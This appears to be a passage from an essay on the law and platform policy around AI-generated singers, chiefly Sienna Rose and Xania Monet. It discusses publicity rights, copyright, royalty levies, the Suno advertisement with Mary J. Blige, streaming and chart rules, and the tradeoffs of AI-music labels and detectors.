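A singer's looks can raise the same problem. The R&B star Victoria Monét complained about the name and looks of the AI singer Xania Monet. Federal judges applying California law have sometimes protected an identity that an advertiser only hinted at. In 1992 the appeals court that had sided with Midler let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an ad showing a robot in a blonde wig and an evening gown next to a board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Victoria Monét would still need to persuade a court that the avatar evoked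 her in particular, not just any glamorous R&B singer.

Sienna Rose's voice is even harder to bring under these laws. If recordings by a thousand women shaped it, each woman would have to show that listeners identify the voice as hers, which becomes less likely the more women contributed. The laws require a resemblance to one person, but the complaint about Sienna Rose concerns what many women supplied. An operator can therefore benefit a little from each woman's work without owing any of them anything under these laws.

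The cover art is in a similar position. Freeform Portland describes dimly lit, 1950s-style portraits modelled on singers such as Sarah Vaughan and Billie Holiday. Unless a portrait could pass for one of these singers, nobody has a claim over its lighting style or vintage microphone.

If TikTok users are right that the operator put a generated face over a real woman's videos, that woman would have a much better case than any of the singers. She would own the copyright in footage she filmed herself, and she could sue over the copying even if nobody could recognise her. She would first need to find out whom to sue, but the distributor that pays the royalties should know who receives them, and a court could order it to tell her.

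Listeners could also sue over the deception, as record buyers did in 1990, but those buyers had paid for particular albums. A Spotify subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether or not Sienna Rose exists, so it's hard to say how much money the deception cost anyone.

Since June 2026, New York law has required advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure that looks like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. Sienna Rose would fit that description quite well. But the law applies to advertisements, and makes exceptions for audio commercials and for promoting creative works, so her songs can go unlabelled.

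### Could the law protect a group or a style?

The argument for protecting a group is that many people developed soul singing. If Black women developed most of what makes an AI soul song worth hearing, a law that pays only recognisable individuals will pay almost none of them, and will pay stars before session singers. A voice blended from many singers could then be more profitable than a clone of one, because it takes too little from each singer for any of them to sue.

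The US Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 forbids selling goods in a way that falsely suggests Native Americans made them. Anyone may still copy the style of a Navajo rug, as long as they tell the truth about who wove it. A similar rule for music would forbid companies from presenting a song as sung by a Black woman when it wasn't.

This precedent would be hard to extend to Black singers. The act relies largely on membership of recognised tribes, which American courts treat as a political status. No institution keeps a list of Black singers, and courts are much stricter in examining laws that classify people by race. Officials would also have to decide how to treat an artist like Telisha Jones, a Black woman who writes Xania Monet's lyrics but doesn't sing them.

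Protecting a style would cause more trouble. In 2018 an appeals court upheld an award of about $5.3 million to Marvin Gaye's family because the 2013 hit "Blurred Lines" had copied his song "Got to Give It Up". A dissenting judge, Jacqueline Nguyen, objected that the decision let the family copyright a musical style. The money went to a Black soul singer's heirs, but Pharrell Williams, a Black producer, was among those who had to pay. Black musicians borrow from soul more than most people do, so they would be obvious targets if somebody, quite likely a record company, owned the style.

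In her work on Lola, Nina Sun Eidsheim argues that no body produces a naturally Black sound. If she is right, a court that protected "the Black female voice" would have to define something that doesn't exist. The definition would probably be a stereotype, and it might even exclude Black women who sing folk or opera.

Paying singers without giving anyone control of a style seems more practical. American law already sets aside 2.5 percent of certain recording royalties from internet and satellite radio for backing singers and other non-featured vocalists. Congress could put a levy on music generators and divide it among everyone who sang on the training recordings. Black women would then receive a share in proportion to their recordings, and nobody would have to measure their influence on "Into the Blue". Companies would have to disclose what they trained on. The levy would do nothing about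 the picture on the cover, and singers who object to AI altogether might not want the money.

### Mary J. Blige's Suno advertisement

Most of these proposals depend on a singer's consent, and an episode in September 2026 showed how a company can get consent wrong even with a star. Suno circulated a short video advertisement with the R&B singer Mary J. Blige. *How Mary J. Blige Got Dragged by Fans* (Strange, 2026) describes somebody in a studio showing her how Suno can duplicate her vocal style. "This is pretty dope," she says. Fans were angry with her for apparently endorsing the software.

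Suno soon withdrew the advertisement. It told *Variety* that it had made a deal with someone who "presented themselves as Ms. Blige's official representative". It said it ended the campaign when it learned that this wasn't true and that Blige was uncomfortable. *Wait, Does Mary J. Blige Actually Hate AI?* (Catlin, 2026) noted on 4 September that Blige's side had not commented, so Suno's account is the only one, and Suno had good reason to blame an intermediary. Nobody has said who the intermediary was or what Suno did to check.

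The clip apparently shows the real Blige, so she may well have agreed to be in the studio and to try the software. But she could have enjoyed a demonstration without agreeing to help sell the product. A singer's label, manager, producer and lawyer may each have authority over part of her career, and a company can easily deal with the wrong one, or with someone who has no authority.

Existing law covers this situation well, because the right of publicity exists mainly to stop advertisers from using a real person's face and voice without permission. The NO FAKES Act might add less than its supporters hope. Only Blige or an authorised representative could sign a valid licence for a replica of her. But as introduced, the bill would make a company like Suno liable only if it knew a replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that honestly believed a false agent could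 escape liability by taking the replica down as soon as it learned the truth.

Blige got the advertisement withdrawn within days, but by then fans had criticised her for a deal she hadn't made. A little-known singer in the same position might never see the advertisement, and Suno might not answer her as quickly.

### What streaming services and charts do

Streaming services can act without waiting for a court or Congress. Their rules differ mainly in whether they cover AI music in general or only the imitation of a particular artist.

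Deezer tags albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks and keeps those tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, though anyone can still search for them. The limit on recommendations would have restricted Sienna Rose most, since many of her listeners found her that way. Listeners would also have known from the tags what they were hearing, although the tags seem to have appeared on her albums gradually.

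Spotify announced its current approach in September 2025. It forbids voice clones of artists who haven't given permission, filters out spam, and lets artists and record labels choose whether to disclose in a song's credits how they used AI. Spotify said it had removed about 75 million spam tracks in the previous twelve months, a figure Freeform Portland also mentions. Frantz complained in February 2026 that credits are "well out of view" and that no AI labels had yet appeared anywhere on the service.

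None of Spotify's measures fits Sienna Rose. Her voice isn't known to be a clone, so the impersonation rule doesn't apply. She released 45 songs in ten weeks, which is a lot for a singer but far fewer than a spammer would upload. Disclosure is voluntary, and an operator who has hidden for a year is unlikely to offer it. The profile stayed open throughout the controversy, as one would expect from these rules.

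Bandcamp, where fans mostly buy music directly from artists, has a much stricter policy. On 13 January 2026, the day after Selena Gomez's post, it banned music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI". It also banned using AI tools to impersonate "other artists or styles". The words "or styles" go further than American copyright, the ELVIS Act or the NO FAKES Act. Read literally, they would cover an AI singer who imitated neo-soul without resembling any particular neo-soul artist. Bandcamp hasn't explained how a person can impersonate a style, but the general ban would already exclude Sienna Rose.

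Still, Bandcamp's ban would have made little difference to her career. Freeform Portland points out that Bandcamp has no editorial playlists for genres and moods, and asks people to buy an album after they have streamed it a few times. An act that depends on half-attentive listeners was unlikely to do well there. Apple Music could have mattered more, but Frantz wrote that it had not yet taken a position.

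Chart rules also vary. Billboard had no rule in 2025 that excluded Xania Monet, Breaking Rust or Solomon Ray. In January 2026, the record industry body that runs Sweden's national chart excluded a folk-pop hit by an act called Jacub because its rules bar songs that are mainly AI-generated. The song had already topped Spotify's Swedish chart, and its producers said that people had shaped it and that AI was only a tool. A rule like Sweden's would have kept Sienna Rose out of the official chart and its publicity, but her three hits were on Spotify's Viral 50, which follows Spotify's rules.

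None of these services appears to have a rule on racial impersonation. Spotify's rule protects particular artists, Deezer's depends on how a recording was made, and Bandcamp's covers artists, production method and style. A service could remove an act like FN Meka for hateful content, but Sienna Rose's pleasant, respectable image would give it no such reason.

A rule against white operators using invented Black singers would be hard to write, because a service would need to know the race of whoever controls an act, and few musicians of any race would want to prove theirs to Spotify. It would be easier to require profiles to say when the person described is fictional. Sienna Rose's biography would then have to drop the claim that she is a singer, whoever runs the account. That would address the deception, but a white operator could still profit from a Black woman's image as long as the profile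 said she was invented.

### The accounts that TikTok and Instagram removed

Social media companies have acted in a case where the complaint centred on race. An investigation in early 2026 found more than 100 accounts that posted sexual AI-generated images and videos of Black women. The accounts were run from 34 countries, according to Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* (2026), which summarises a post about the findings. The post argues that the accounts show explicit anti-Blackness and that the exploitation will get worse unless solutions keep up with the technology.

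The average of about three accounts per country suggests that many separate operators are copying a method that works, though one operator can make accounts appear to come from several countries. The total includes only the accounts the investigators found, so it doesn't show how common such accounts are, either overall or compared with AI accounts that depict white or Asian women.

In June, Hill (2026) reported in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that TikTok and Instagram were taking steps to remove AI influencers who appeared to use Black women's content without consent. Critics were angry about caricature and sexualisation, but the reported reason for the removals was only the use of real women's content without consent. A company can enforce a rule against that by comparing two videos, without deciding what counts as digital blackface or asking who runs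 an account.

The same reasoning would justify removing Sienna Rose's TikTok clips if someone showed that they used a real woman's footage. It wouldn't justify removing her songs, because no one can compare "Into the Blue" with an original and identify what the operator took. Her material is also much milder than that of the accounts in the investigation. The album *Date Night* includes tracks called "Loud Moaning" and "Deep Intensive Kissing", but the act's overall image is warm and romantic.

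Operators can comply with a rule against stolen content by generating everything from scratch. The women whose content was stolen would no longer see their bodies under strangers' faces, which would be an improvement for them, but the sexual caricature of Black women would continue.

### Objections to labels and bans

Any rule about AI music will sometimes affect human musicians by mistake, and they will make up a larger share of those affected where AI music is rare. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 songs on a service are AI-generated, and that a detector flags all of them along with 1 percent of human songs. It would wrongly flag 98 human songs, about a third of all the songs it flagged. That share would be far lower among uploads to Deezer, around half of which are AI tracks.

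Bandcamp asks users to report suspected AI music, but users are less reliable than a good detector. Freeform Portland expects false reports because people are so poor at telling AI songs from human ones. It also notes that Bandcamp's policy lets the company remove music on suspicion alone. A mistaken removal can end an artist's income from the site, which is worse than the embarrassment and possible loss of listeners from a mistaken label.

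The risk varies between musicians. The experimental composer Holly Herndon and the electronic musician Lee Gamble both use AI and sell music on Bandcamp. Gamble made a choir of artificial voices with a neural network for his 2023 project *Models*. Freeform Portland thinks both musicians are unlikely to lose their pages, because they have respected labels and have often explained their methods. An unknown singer who doesn't use AI may have more to fear, since she has no interviews to point to.

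Songs made partly with AI are the other difficulty. Frantz, who wants a prominent label like the one for explicit lyrics, says many musicians in Los Angeles already use a Suno snare drum or a burst of synthesizer in popular songs. Few people would call those songs AI-generated, but there is no obvious point at which the AI part becomes "substantial". A song might combine a poet's own words with a synthetic voice, or a human singer with a melody that software wrote. Herndon called Bandcamp's ban "a tourniquet" and argued against enforcing a strict division between human and AI music.

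A label could instead list what software did, with separate entries for the lyrics, voice, instruments and mixing. Spotify's credits are a step toward this. The voice entry matters most to critics of Sienna Rose, and it could appear next to the artist's name instead of in the credits. Such a label would also describe Xania Monet accurately, without suggesting that Telisha Jones had done nothing.

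If only honest artists fill in voluntary labels, listeners may assume that anything without a label is human, and more detailed labels won't fix this. Sienna Rose could look more convincing under such a system than she did without it. A service can reduce the problem by checking disclosures with a detector, but then it needs a way for people to appeal. A singer could send in the separate vocal track from her session, including the coughs and false starts, and that would usually settle the matter if the service paid someone to listen to it.
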